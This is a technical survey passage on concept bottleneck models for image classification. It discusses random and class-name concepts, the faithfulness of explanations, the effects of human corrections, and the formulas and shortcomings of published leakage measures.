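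Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, proved a theorem about random concepts. Let every entry of A be an independent draw from a standard normal distribution, and let wᵀx + b be the score that a direct linear classifier gives to one class. The best linear head on top of Ax approximates that score with an expected squared error of

- at most λ(1 − k/d)‖w‖² if k < d,
- 0 if k ≥ d.

Here λ is the largest eigenvalue of the features' covariance matrix, which is the variance of the features in the direction where they vary most.

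The proof uses the fact that a label head can reproduce only the part of w in the row space of A. With random rows, that space is a random k-dimensional subspace of the d-dimensional feature space. On average it contains a fraction k/d of the squared length of w, and the remaining 1 − k/d is lost. Multiplying this loss by λ gives the largest error it could cause in the class score. For k ≥ d, the head can undo A with a pseudoinverse, which generalises the matrix inverse in the worked example.

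With 512 features and 256 random concepts, the bound is still half of its starting value, yet Yan and colleagues lost little accuracy with that many concepts. The bound is pessimistic because it assumes the features vary as much in every direction as they do in the one where they vary most. Image features usually vary a lot in some directions and very little in most others, and losing a direction with no variation doesn't reduce accuracy. Small errors in a class score also don't matter unless they change which class scores highest.

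Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, build their argument on this property. *Post-hoc* CBMs keep an existing image network fixed and train only the concept probes and the label head, as Label-free CBM does. Suppose the network's d features always lie in a flat subspace with only m dimensions. Every feature vector is then x = Uz, where the m columns of U are perpendicular vectors of length 1 and z contains m numbers. Random concept probes P give the scores

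c = Px = (PU)z.

With at least m concepts, PU has full column rank with probability 1, so its pseudoinverse (PU)⁺ recovers z exactly. The features are then x = U(PU)⁺c, and a classifier with weights W_g can make its original predictions from the concept scores as W_g U(PU)⁺c. If 2,048 features varied in only 100 dimensions, 100 random concepts would be enough, even though the theorem's factor 1 − k/d would still be 0.95.

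Schmalwasser and colleagues also allow a reversible function, such as tanh, between the random probes and the label head. The function preserves the information in the scores, so a flexible enough head can reverse it. The usual design has a linear head, which can't, so this part of the argument doesn't apply there. But it does show that a non-linear function alone doesn't protect against random concepts.

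Real features are more likely to lie near a curved surface than in a flat subspace. For that case, the paper uses a version of the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a classic result on random projections. It guarantees that, with probability 1 − p, a random projection changes no distance between points on the surface by more than a small proportion ε, if the number of concepts is of the order of

m · log(dVR/(τε)) · log(1/p) / ε².

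V, R and τ describe the size and shape of the surface. The required number grows in proportion to m but only with the logarithm of d, so the number of dimensions the features actually use matters most. But preserving distances doesn't guarantee that a linear head will do well. On a curved surface, the label head may have to be a neural network.

Schmalwasser and colleagues then built CBMs with frozen random probes and trained only a linear label head, using CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, CUB and a synthetic dataset called Elements. As the number of random concepts grew, accuracy approached that of the network without a bottleneck, and a linear decoder could reconstruct the original features from the concept scores with less error. CBMs with real concept lists did only marginally better than CBMs with the same number of random probes.

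### Fewer concepts per class

Since random concepts need numbers to work, one way to limit them is to let each class use only a few. Srivastava and colleagues measure this with the *number of effective concepts* (NEC), the average number of concepts with non-zero weight per class:

NEC = (1/C) · Σᵢ Σⱼ 1{Bᵢⱼ ≠ 0}.

C is the number of classes, and the term in the sum is 1 if concept j has a nonzero weight for class i and 0 otherwise. To reach a chosen NEC, they train the label head under a strong sparsity penalty, relax the penalty until the NEC is close to the target, and then delete the smallest remaining weights.

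On CIFAR-10, a random concept layer came close to the best accuracy at a high NEC, but its accuracy dropped quickly as the NEC fell. The next table compares accuracy at an NEC of 5. VLG-CBM, Srivastava and colleagues' own model, learns its concepts from the output of an object detector.

| Dataset | Image network | Random concepts | Label-free CBM | VLG-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CLIP | 67.55% | 84.05% | 88.55% |
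| CIFAR-100 | CLIP | 29.52% | 56.52% | 65.73% |
| ImageNet | CLIP | 18.04% | 52.88% | 59.74% |
| CUB | CLIP | 25.37% | 31.35% | 60.38% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 41.49% | 60.30% | 73.15% |
| CUB | ResNet-18 | 68.91% | 53.51% | 75.79% |

In the first five rows, a small NEC separates real concepts from random ones fairly well, although 18% or 41% accuracy on a thousand classes is still high for meaningless concepts. It fails to separate them in the last row, where random concepts beat Label-free CBM's real ones by 15 points and come within 7 points of VLG-CBM.

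Random concepts probably classify well here because the image network, a ResNet-18, had already been trained to recognise CUB's 200 species. Its features separate the species well, so even a few random mixtures of those features may be enough to tell most species apart. With CLIP's features, which weren't trained on CUB, random concepts reached only 25% accuracy. Accuracy at a small NEC is therefore hard to interpret without a random baseline on the same network.

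NEC limits the number of concepts used for each class but not the total across classes. With 200 classes and five weights each, the label head has a thousand weights, enough to use all 512 random concepts. This also makes some comparisons unfair. Yan and colleagues' model has a dense label head, in which every class uses every concept, so an NEC of 5 limits it to five concepts for the entire dataset. It got 3.77% on ImageNet, well below the random layer, which had 4,096 concepts available.

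A small NEC also doesn't rule out concepts that name the class, since the identity-matrix model built from class names has an NEC of 1. Scores that track a class should classify well at a small NEC too, because the head needs little more than a score that follows one species to recognise that species. VLG-CBM's high accuracy in the table is therefore good evidence that its concepts aren't random, but weaker evidence that they measure what their names describe.

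### What the learned head conceals

Schmalwasser and colleagues tested this last point directly by comparing an ordinary learned label head with a fixed one that cannot adapt to the concept scores. Each of their Elements images contains one geometric object with a shape, a colour and a texture, such as a red striped square. The task is to tell 36 kinds of object apart, and a simple rule gives the right class from the true concepts. The fixed head applies this rule to the concept scores. If each score measures the concept it is named after, both heads should do well.

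The table compares several ways of training the concept probes. The probes in the second row were trained on images that look very different from those in the task, such as abstract patterns.

| Source of the concept labels | Concept accuracy | Learned head | Fixed head |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, task images | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| True labels, very different images | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.21 |
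| True labels, 25% changed at random | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| CLIP | 0.56 | 0.99 | 0.54 |
| DINOv3 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Grounding DINO, as in VLG-CBM | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.04 |

The learned head was almost perfect in every row. With the probes trained on Grounding DINO's labels, the fixed head was right 4% of the time, barely better than the 3% expected from guessing. The same concept scores therefore contain enough information to identify almost every object, but they don't match the concepts' names, and the learned head learned its own mapping from scores to objects.

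Concept accuracy is a poor guide to these results because most of the correct labels are "no", as on CUB. Grounding DINO scored 0.85, yet Schmalwasser and colleagues found that it struggled to recognise the concepts at all. They attributed this to its training on natural images, since the Elements objects are simple shapes on a white background. The 4% is therefore a warning about using the method on unfamiliar images, and the result could be much better on photographs.

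The row with random errors is at least as instructive, because a quarter of wrong labels did almost no harm. Schmalwasser and colleagues derive a condition for this. If c̃ is the label used in training and c* the true one, linear probes end up the same as with true labels when

E[(c̃ − c*) · xⱼ] = 0 for every feature j,

that is, when the labelling errors have no systematic relation to the image features. Strictly speaking, random flips don't satisfy this. A "yes" can only change to "no" and the reverse, so the errors depend on the true label and through it on the features. But symmetrical flips pull all the predicted probabilities towards one half without changing which images rank highest, so the probes can still learn the right distinction.

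A vision-language model repeats its mistakes. If it reports a boat whenever it detects water, the probe for "boat" learns to detect water, and more training images won't correct this. The label head can still use that probe effectively when water helps identify the class.

Schmalwasser and colleagues propose ranking sources of concept labels by how strongly their errors correlate with the image features. On Elements, the average correlation was 0.142 for Grounding DINO, 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3, so Grounding DINO ranks first. But with the fixed head, Grounding DINO's probes did by far the worst of the three, and DINOv3's did the best. The differences in correlation are small, and the measure doesn't account for the size of the errors, so it seems too crude to be the only basis for choosing between models.

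## What explanations and corrections are worth when concepts repeat the class

Class-name mirroring is a bigger problem for a model's users than for its developers. It reduces accuracy only slightly, because a learned label head adapts to whatever the concept scores measure, but users rely on those scores to understand and correct the model's predictions.

### What a reader learns

Suppose a CBM labels a photograph "goldfish" and shows the concept that contributed most. If that concept is also "goldfish", the explanation is accurate because the model relied on the concept's score, but the reader learns nothing beyond the label.

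Research on written explanations has a precise way to express this. Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022), in *REV*, evaluate the sentences that language models write to justify their answers. They call an explanation vacuous if it only joins the question and the answer into a statement. If the question is where to keep mushrooms fresh and the answer is "refrigerator", the vacuous explanation is that mushrooms keep fresh in the refrigerator. Chen's team trains one model to predict the answer y from the vacuous explanation b, and another to predict it from b together with the real explanation r. The score is the difference between the two log-probabilities:

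REV = log g(y | r, b) − log g′(y | b).

The score is zero if the explanation r adds nothing to b. Two older measures, which only capture how much an explanation helps a model predict the answer, gave vacuous explanations high scores. *RORA* (2024) warns that a bad explanation can score very high by restating the label. A class-name concept scores high for the same reason if developers judge each concept by how well it predicts the class.

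A concept score that tracks the class can tell the reader something false about the image. "Goldfish, because of a long, flowing tail" adds information to the label, but the tail may not be visible. REV might well give this explanation a positive score, since it can do so even for a justification of a wrong answer. Someone looking at a clear photograph will probably notice that the tail isn't visible, but a doctor using a CBM because the x-ray is hard to read may not notice the equivalent mistake, especially if the reported feature is typical of the disease.

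An irrelevant concept is an arbitrary name for a mixture of image features. If "magistrate" contributes most to "goldfish", the word happens to be attached to a mixture that favours goldfish, though few readers would mistake it for a reason. Another list of unrelated words would probably give much the same predictions with different explanations.

### Stoves, kitchens and birds

A concept can name an object without being a class-name concept. For the class "kitchen", the concept "stove" is good evidence, but the concept "kitchen" is not. A workable test is whether someone could tell that the concept applies while still undecided about the class. A person can see a stove before deciding whether the room is a kitchen or a showroom, but can't tell that it is a kitchen without deciding the class.

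The criterion allows concepts that fit only one class. A birdwatcher can see a scarlet shoulder patch first and then conclude that the bird is a red-winged blackbird. "Fruit squeezed for breakfast juice" fails because a photograph of an orange doesn't show the squeezing, which a viewer can infer only after recognising the orange.

Superclasses are usually acceptable as concepts. Xie and colleagues argue that people find it more natural to recognise a bird first and then use its soft grey back to identify a chickadee. Their model therefore predicts two levels of class, such as "dog" and "Tibetan mastiff", each from its own concepts. "Dog" is legitimate evidence for "Tibetan mastiff", but at the upper level it would only repeat the class. The lower classifier doesn't receive the upper prediction as an input, so the model predicts "bird" alongside "chickadee" without using one to reach the other,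 although training encourages the two levels to agree.

The criterion covers only the wording of concepts, so a "stove" score can still track the class, as it does when it stays high for a kitchen whose stove is outside the picture. Concepts that name legitimate objects can also lead to a wrong prediction. In an example from *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), the model chose "barbershop" over the correct "barber chair" because it responded more strongly to "a customer".

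### A correction worked through

A small label head shows what happens when a person corrects a class-name concept. It has two classes, goldfish and tench, and three concepts. The weights are invented:

total = 8·"goldfish" + 1·"orange" + 1·"long, flowing tail" − 5.

The model predicts goldfish if the total is positive and tench otherwise. Suppose it gets all three concepts wrong for an image of a goldfish in murky water.

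| Correction | "goldfish" | "orange" | "long, flowing tail" | Total | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | −1.9 | tench |
| "orange" | 0.3 | 1 | 0.6 | −1.0 | tench |
| "orange" and tail | 0.3 | 1 | 1 | −0.6 | tench |
| "goldfish" | 1 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 3.7 | goldfish |

Correcting the two visible features doesn't change the prediction. They can affect it only when the "goldfish" score is between 0.375 and 0.625. Correcting "goldfish" does change the prediction, but the person could just as well have overwritten the prediction directly.

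A head without the class name responds to corrections as its designers intended. If the total is 3·"orange" + 3·"long, flowing tail" − 3, the same photograph starts at −0.9. Correcting "orange" alone raises the total to 1.8, so the model predicts goldfish.

When a concept score tracks the class, a truthful correction can make a right prediction wrong. Suppose the tail score follows the class, and the head has learned a weight of 8 for it and 1 for "orange", with the same constant of −5. A goldfish photographed from the front scores 0.9 for the tail and 1 for "orange", so the total is 3.2 and the prediction is right. Someone who sees no tail in the photo sets that score to 0. The total falls to −4, and the model predicts tench.

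Saralajew and colleagues argue that the label head learns what a concept score means from the model's own scores, so if the "curved beak" score follows the species, the head uses it as evidence of the species. A person who checks the beak then enters a value with a different meaning. They did not test this argument with interventions. An independently trained head learns from the concept labels instead, but if those labels are assigned by class, they also follow the species.

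An experiment in *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* resembles the tail example. The researchers took CUB photographs for which the model had predicted every concept correctly and applied a common rule that sets uncertain concepts to zero. Errors rose to more than seven times their original level. In their example, a black tern's wings are out of sight, and setting "black wings" to zero removes evidence for the right species because the by-class label is still "black". The paper concludes that people should avoid this kind of correction. The result could also mean that the "black wings" concept never indicated whether black wings were visible in the photograph.

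### Why measured gains can mislead

Most intervention experiments don't involve people. Koh and colleagues used an oracle, a procedure that takes each concept's true value from the dataset. For a class-name concept, the true value is the class label. In the first goldfish head, setting "goldfish" to 1 always gives a total of at least 3, and setting it to 0 gives at most −3. One correction per photograph would therefore bring accuracy to 100%, however inaccurate the model was before, and the model would appear ideally correctable.

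No published experiment seems to measure how much class-name concepts inflate intervention results. The nearest evidence comes from CUB's by-class labels. In *A Closer Look*, correcting all the concepts reduced the error on CUB to 0%, while the error remained around 29% on SkinCon, a set of skin-disease images with concepts annotated by experts. The datasets differ in many ways, and SkinCon's concepts may not contain enough information to identify the disease. But the perfect result on CUB is easy to explain, because a complete set of by-class labels identifies the species.

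When concepts repeat the class, correcting some of them gives the model part of the label. Correcting the 12 concepts that the model was least certain about halved the error, which took 43 corrections when concepts were chosen at random. Telling 200 species apart takes at least eight yes-or-no answers, so 12 well-chosen ones can narrow down the species considerably. Koh and colleagues corrected only concepts visible in the photograph, but still called their CUB results "optimistic" because they assumed that experts make no mistakes and that all birds of a species share the same concepts.

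Crowdworkers' own answers would presumably help much less. The best classifier that Saralajew's team trained on those answers reached only 37.5% accuracy, so replacing every concept score with them could make a model that starts above 70% less accurate. The same article on interventions gives the example of black terns, most of which have black underparts in CUB, though a few have white ones. After training on by-class labels, correcting the underparts concept for a tern with white underparts helps only if the new value is "black".

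When a dataset has no concept labels, the correct class can influence corrections more directly. *Chat-CBM* (2025), which uses a language model as its label head, calls direct user intervention on existing CBMs for such datasets nearly infeasible. In its experiments, an assistant language model receives the correct class and chooses which concepts to emphasise, remove or add. It can therefore pick corrections that lead to the right answer whether or not they describe the photograph. Another experiment supplies Wikipedia descriptions of the correct class with the name replaced by "the bird" or "the animal", but the label still determines which description is used.

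Two published checks would miss a class-name concept. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* compares an intervention with a control that assigns the concept labels to the wrong concepts. Accuracy was 83.2% on CUB with the proper assignment and 53.5% with the shuffled one (87.1% and 81.1% on ImageNet), so the gain depends on changing the right concepts. A class-name concept would also pass this check, because a class label helps only when it is assigned to the concept that names the class. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) adds deliberately wrong corrections, on the grounds that a model that bypasses its bottleneck should react less to both right and wrong corrections. The first goldfish head reacts strongly to both, since setting "goldfish" to 0 turns any goldfish into a tench.

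Some corrections can't reveal the label because they are made without knowing the class of any test photograph. *Discover-then-Name* (2024) applies one such correction to a whole model at once. The model separates landbirds from waterbirds, and in its training photographs the background always matches the type of bird. Keeping only the concepts related to birds raised accuracy significantly, most importantly for birds on the wrong background, while removing those concepts caused a large drop. This is better evidence that the concept names are useful than results from corrections that could reveal the label.

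### The case for tolerating leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga argues against treating all leakage as a defect. Concept lists are almost always incomplete, because annotation is expensive and nobody can foresee every concept a task will need. Lists from language models don't solve this, since CBMs built on them still tend to be less accurate than ordinary networks. People rarely accept a large loss of accuracy for interpretability, so the missing information has to reach the label head some other way.

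He calls leakage *benign* under two conditions. Here X is the image, Y is the class, and C is the true concepts. C̄ᵢ is the part of the model's representation that changes when concept i is corrected, Rᵢ is the part that stays the same, and R is all the Rᵢ together.

- *Sufficiency*: I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C). The untouched part contains everything the image reveals about the class beyond the concepts.
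- *Localisation*: I(Y; C̄ᵢ | Rᵢ, Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y; Cᵢ | C₋ᵢ). The part that a person corrects contributes as much about the class as the true concept does, given the other concepts (Ĉ₋ᵢ in the model, C₋ᵢ in truth).

To encourage this, he adds a loss term, L_int, which is the classification error after every listed concept is set to its true value. Under idealised assumptions, minimising this loss is equivalent to achieving sufficiency. Localisation is harder to train for directly, but he suggests networks will tend towards it because reusing the corrected value is simpler than storing the same information elsewhere.

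His main experiment uses CUB with only 22 concepts. A strict, independently trained CBM reached 47.6% accuracy. A hybrid model with 500 extra unnamed activations, trained with a strong L_int, reached 73.3% and improved further with corrections. It predicted the concepts about as well as the strict model, with an AUROC of 93.7% against the strict model's 93.9%. Of the five largest weights for each species, the two models shared 4.3 on average, nearly as many as two strict models trained from different random starts (4.5). A hybrid trained without L_int shared 2.0 with the strict model.

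This argument is serious because, if the strict model explains its decisions no better than the hybrid one, giving up 26 points of accuracy gains nothing. But two of the measurements supporting it are weaker than they look. The concept AUROC is measured against labels assigned by class, which a model can match by recognising the species. The overlap covers only the five largest weights, while hundreds of smaller weights on unnamed activations could together decide the class.

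The argument doesn't apply to class-name concepts. When the class names are on the list, I(Y; X | C) is zero, so leakage has no missing information to supply. The argument also doesn't apply to irrelevant concepts. The true value of "magistrate" is "no" for almost every animal photograph, so any class information in its score has nothing to do with the concept. The hybrid model's extra activations may carry equally obscure information, but they have no names that could mislead a reader.

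The argument is hard to apply to scores that track the class. It could excuse class information stored beside a correct "long, flowing tail" score, for instance in a longer vector for the same concept, but not a score that marks a tail as present when there isn't one. In an ordinary CBM, each concept has only one number, so a correction overwrites whatever else that number contained. Espinosa Zarlenga believes his argument applies most strongly to CBMs built on vision-language models, because their concept lists are so incomplete. That supports giving these models an extra path to the label head, but it doesn't make their concept scores correct. Saralajew and colleagues broadly share his view of leakage, but add that researchers need to know where the extra information comes from before calling it benign.

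### Corrections that make the prediction worse

Meeting both conditions, localisation and sufficiency, doesn't guarantee that corrections help. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) prove in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* that a correction can increase the expected squared error by any chosen amount even when localisation holds exactly and sufficiency almost exactly. Espinosa Zarlenga, a co-author, had already noted that the conditions aren't enough on their own because the label head also matters.

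Suppose, for example, that the class depends only on whether a fish is orange, and the "orange" score is wrong for 10% of images. A side channel carries a signal that is on for exactly those images, and the label head reverses the score whenever the signal is on. The model then classifies every image correctly. But if a person corrects one of the wrong scores, the signal stays on, so the head reverses the corrected score and predicts the wrong class.

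Verghese and colleagues then trained hybrid CBMs on CUB with 80 different lists of 50 concepts and corrected the concepts one at a time in 512 random orders. With L_int, correcting all 50 concepts reduced the average loss slightly. But 91.2% of the orders passed through at least one stage where the loss was higher than before any correction. That matters because few people will check all 50 concepts. Adding a second penalty, for any single correction that increases the loss, reduced that share to 51.4%. Class accuracy stayed at about 78% throughout.

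The 91.2% overstates the problem because it counts any increase, however small. The largest increase along the way averaged 0.0054, and correcting everything reduced the loss by only 0.0019. Corrections seem to have neither helped nor hurt these models much, which is a poor result for a method meant to let people fix mistakes.

### What people gained in an experiment

Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, tested CBMs with 705 people in two studies, one on judging whether emails were fraudulent and one on telling two sparrow species apart. Each person classified ten items under one of four conditions: no support, the model's label, the label with six concepts, or the label with six concepts that the person could change. The model was right on eight of the ten.

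| Task | No support | Label only | Label and concepts | Concepts that people can change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emails | 76% | 81% | 83% | 83% |
| Sparrows | 73% | 79% | 82% | 83% |

Neither study included class-name concepts, but the label-only group is a good stand-in for them, since a concept that repeats the label adds no information and can't help people spot the model's mistakes. People who saw real concepts were two to four percentage points more accurate overall than those who saw only the label, differences that could be due to chance. The gap was larger for emails the model got wrong. People who saw fixed concepts judged 68% of those emails correctly, compared with 55% for people who saw only the label.

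People mostly used corrections sensibly. In the sparrow task, they changed 33% of the concepts that the model had wrong and 5% of those it had right. They were 88% accurate on images where they changed a concept and 79% accurate on the others. About a third of the participants who could change concepts never did. Without them, the group's accuracy on sparrows was 86%, which was better than with the label alone by a difference that was just statistically significant. The participants who changed concepts may simply have been more careful. Bogani and colleagues doubt that this explains everything, because leaving out participants who never changed a concept made no difference in the email task, where changing concepts didn't improve accuracy.

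These results come from favourable conditions. The label head was independently trained. The researchers chose sparrow photographs in which all six concepts were visible and checked the labels by hand, avoiding the errors in CUB's by-class labels, which could have confused participants. Even so, participants who changed concepts rated the model lower than the label-only group did on one of eight trust questions, about whether the model could do better than a novice. Bogani and colleagues suspect that frequent concept errors would undermine trust further, even in a model that classifies well.

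## Tests for concepts that carry the class

A developer would want to find mirrored concepts before anyone relies on them, but most published tests look for irrelevant concepts or leakage. Class-name concepts pass nearly all of these tests and score higher than real features on a few.

### Entropy of the concept scores

Tapli and colleagues propose a measure called *goodness of concepts*, which a developer can compute before training a CBM. It needs only the images, the concept list and a vision-language model. The vision-language model scores each image against every concept. Tapli and colleagues standardise these scores, keep the 100 highest for each image, and turn them into shares that add up to 1:

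pⱼ = exp(cⱼ) / Σₘ exp(cₘ).

The measure is the entropy of the shares, averaged over all images:

H = −Σⱼ pⱼ log pⱼ.

If all 100 concepts score the same, the entropy is log 100, or about 4.605. It falls as a few concepts account for more of the total score. Tapli and colleagues treat low values as better because a good explanation should involve few concepts. A second version averages the scores over each class before computing the entropy.

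The next table shows the per-image results with SAIL as the vision-language model. Places365 is a dataset of scenes.

| Concept list | ImageNet, 100 classes | CUB | Places365 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant concepts | 3.660 | 4.305 | 3.077 |
| Roman law | 4.504 | 4.491 | 4.505 |
| Random strings | 4.565 | 4.553 | 4.566 |

On ImageNet, an even spread over about 39, 90 and 96 concepts would give these values. The three lists keep the same order if the cut-off is 10 or 250 concepts instead of 100.

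The result depends heavily on the vision-language model, though. With CLIP, the relevant list and the Roman law list are nearly tied on ImageNet, with entropies of 4.479 and 4.480. On CUB, the Roman law list does better than the birds' own attributes, at 4.422 against 4.456. Tapli and colleagues tested four models on three datasets, and the Roman law list had lower entropy than the relevant list in four of the twelve combinations. They nonetheless conclude that the measure clearly separates relevant from irrelevant lists in every case. Random strings scored worse than the relevant list in all twelve, but sometimes by only 0.02.

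They also used entropy to clean up a list that mixed 75% CUB attributes with 25% random words. Of the concepts removed to lower the entropy, 17.9% were random words, compared with 13.7% when concepts were removed at random. These figures are hard to interpret because about 25% of the concepts removed at random should be random words, and a useful measure should do better than that.

The published tables don't include a list of class names, but the formula suggests that such a list would have very low entropy, which counts as a good result. For a photograph of a goldfish, a list of four class names with standardised scores of (3, 0, 0, 0) has an entropy of 0.53 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). A list of four visible features, two of which fit the goldfish moderately well, might score (1, 1, 0, 0), which gives 1.28, close to the maximum of 1.39. Part of the difference comes from the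 class name's higher score, but two features that each score 3 still give 0.88. A developer who picks the list with the lowest entropy would therefore pick the class names.

The per-class version may also favour scores that track the class. If only half the goldfish photographs show the tail, a faithful "tail" score is high for only that half, which lowers its class average. A score that is high for every goldfish photograph keeps the average high and the entropy low. This too is an inference from the formula, not a published result.

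The number of effective concepts (NEC) has a similar bias. The identity-matrix model built from class names needs only one weight per class, whereas a bird species that shares each of its features with other species usually needs several weights. Comparing concept lists at a small NEC therefore favors class names.

### Information beyond the true concept

Leakage measures require more data than entropy does, because they compare the model's concept scores with the true concept labels. Most use mutual information, I(A; B), which is the amount by which knowing A reduces the uncertainty about B, measured here in bits. One bit is the information given by the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.

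Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, define two scores. *Concepts-task leakage* (CTL) is the extra information that a concept score ĉᵢ carries about the class y, compared with the true concept cᵢ:

CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] / H(y)).

H(y) is the entropy of the class labels, and dividing by it keeps the score between 0 and 1. A negative difference counts as zero, because it means that the model has learned the concept badly. *Interconcept leakage* (ICL) makes the same comparison for pairs of concepts:

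ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, I(ĉᵢ; ĉⱼ)/√(H(ĉᵢ)H(ĉⱼ)) − I(cᵢ; cⱼ)/√(H(cᵢ)H(cⱼ))).

The measure is positive when the scores for two concepts predict each other better than the true concepts predict each other. For example, if the scores for "orange" and "long, flowing tail" both follow the class "goldfish", they rise and fall together even in photographs that show only one of the two features.

Models with the same accuracy can differ greatly in leakage. On a dataset of computer-generated shapes, Parisini and colleagues trained two CBMs with perfect concept and class accuracy. When they replaced all the concept scores with the true values, one model's class accuracy stayed the same and the other's fell by 67 percentage points. Together, CTL and ICL correctly identified the second model as leakier. Across eight datasets and settings, CTL's correlation with this drop in accuracy ranged from 0.49 to 0.84, and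 on CUB it was 0.72. An older measure, the Oracle Impurity Score, trains small networks to predict each true concept from the scores of the others. Its correlations ranged from −0.06 to 0.82, and it gave high values even to models with yes-or-no concepts and independently trained heads, which Parisini and colleagues regard as free of leakage by construction.

*Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) also uses the two scores and studies how they relate to concept detection accuracy. It normalises ICL differently from Parisini and colleagues, so its values aren't directly comparable with theirs.

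Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, take all the true concepts into account at once. Their measure is the information about the class that the scores add once the true concepts are known:

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c).

Leakage can be estimated by training one classifier to predict the class from the true concepts and another to predict it from the true concepts and the model's concept scores. The estimate is the first classifier's average log loss minus the second's.

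Makonnen and colleagues tested this on synthetic data in which they could set the amount of leakage. They used five classes, 50 or 200 concepts and up to 10,000 examples. The estimates followed the true amount in nearly every configuration, but their quality depended on the classifier. XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, was the most reliable. Random forests often gave negative estimates, although leakage can't be negative. The concept scores were constructed directly rather than produced by a trained model, except in a preliminary experiment with a jointly trained CBM, also on synthetic data.

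### Why a class name shows no excess

All three formulas use the true concept as the baseline. That works badly if the true concept is the class.

Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of goldfish, tench, cardinals and blue jays. The class label then has an entropy of 2 bits. The true answer to "is it a goldfish?" is yes for a quarter of the images and depends only on the class, so it carries

−¼ log₂ ¼ − ¾ log₂ ¾ = 0.81 bits

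about the label. A model that recognises goldfish perfectly produces scores that carry the same 0.81 bits. The difference is zero, and so is the CTL. The table adds some other cases, all of them constructed.

| Concept and score | Bits in the true concept | Bits in the score | CTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| "goldfish", recognised perfectly | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0 |
| "fins", true of both fish and recognised perfectly | 1 | 1 | 0 |
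| "tail", visible in half the goldfish photographs and no others, with a score that follows goldfish; by-instance labels | 0.29 | 0.81 | 0.26 |
| The same "tail" score; by-class labels | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0 |
| "magistrate", never true, with a score that separates fish from birds | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |

Without subtracting a baseline, a test that flagged the concepts whose scores carry the most information about the label would flag useful shared features like "fins" before class names like "goldfish". The difference in information grows with the number of classes. With 200 equally common species, the name of one species carries only 0.045 bits, while a feature that half the species share carries 1 bit.

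A class-name concept can get a positive CTL if its score is graded. For example, the "goldfish" score might be high for goldfish, medium for tench and low for both birds. It would then carry 1.5 bits, giving a CTL of 0.34. The CTL is positive because the score carries extra information about tench. Restating the class "goldfish" still doesn't raise it.

The measure of Makonnen and colleagues has the same problem in a stronger form. If all four class names are on the list, the true concepts determine the class and H(y | c) is zero. The model's scores can't add any information about the class, so the leakage is always zero. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* measures leakage as the model's class accuracy minus the best accuracy achievable from the true concepts, with negative values set to zero. With class names on the list, the best achievable accuracy is 100%, so this leakage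 is also always zero. None of these papers discusses class names as concepts, so these problems are inferences, but they follow directly from the definitions.

The "tail" rows of the table show that CTL can detect a class-tracking score if the true labels describe the individual photograph, but on CUB they usually don't. Parisini and colleagues report that a label head trained on CUB's complete true concepts reached 100% accuracy. Classifiers trained on crowdworkers' own answers reached no more than 37.5% in the audit by Saralajew and colleagues, so Parisini and colleagues must have used by-class labels. With by-class labels, a model that recognised every species and looked up each one's concepts in a table would get a CTL and an ICL of exactly zero. Real CBMs can still get positive values on CUB because their scores are graded.

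Labeling concepts separately for each instance makes it possible to detect concept scores that track the class, but it can also cause false alarms. When crowdworkers make mistakes, their answers carry less information about the species than the actual features do. An accurate concept probe's scores would then carry more information about the species than the crowdworkers' answers, so the probe would appear to leak.

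Irrelevant concepts are easy to detect in principle, as the "magistrate" row shows, because their true value is always "no". But label-free CBMs have no true concept labels to compare with. Parisini and colleagues expect these models to leak like other sequentially trained CBMs, and recommend testing them on datasets that have concept annotations.

### A model that ignores its concepts

*Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) introduces a synthetic benchmark that clearly shows the limits of leakage scores. Each image shows a cartoon robot, and the task is to classify it as one of two fictional types, Glorps or Drents. The researchers chose the rule that assigns the type, so they know which body parts matter. They also control which concepts the models learn. In the version used here, the models learn six shapes of feet, but the test images contain ten.

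The study measured leakage in four designs: the standard CBM, the CEM, ProbCBM and ECBM. ProbCBM represents each concept as a probability distribution, and ECBM trains concept detection and class prediction together through a single energy function.

| Leakage score | ECBM | Standard CBM | CEM | ProbCBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTL | 0.0017 | 0.0523 | 0.0982 | 0.1084 |
| ICL | 0.0000 | 0.0124 | 0.0240 | 0.0414 |

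ECBM appears to have almost no leakage. Skirzyński and colleagues explain that, until someone corrects a concept, it predicts the class from the image and not from its concepts. Its concept scores therefore don't need to carry extra class information. The figures come from a single training run, so the ranking of the other three models could change with another run, but the reason for ECBM's low score would still apply.

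CTL and ICL therefore can't show whether a model uses its concepts. A developer has to check that separately, for instance by inspecting the model's architecture or comparing its accuracy with that of a classifier fitted to the concept scores alone.

Correcting concepts also reveals the problem in ECBM, because the model switches to its concepts after the first correction. In another version of the benchmark, with concepts written by a language model, correcting at most one concept per robot lowered ECBM's accuracy from 84.5% to 67.6%.

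### Corrections as a test

Parisini and colleagues consider a fall in accuracy after corrections a sure sign of leakage in an ordinary CBM, because a head that used only the concepts should do better with the right values. They add that good results after corrections don't prove that leakage is absent. For models with a side channel, even a fall is hard to interpret, given the harmful corrections that Verghese and colleagues found.

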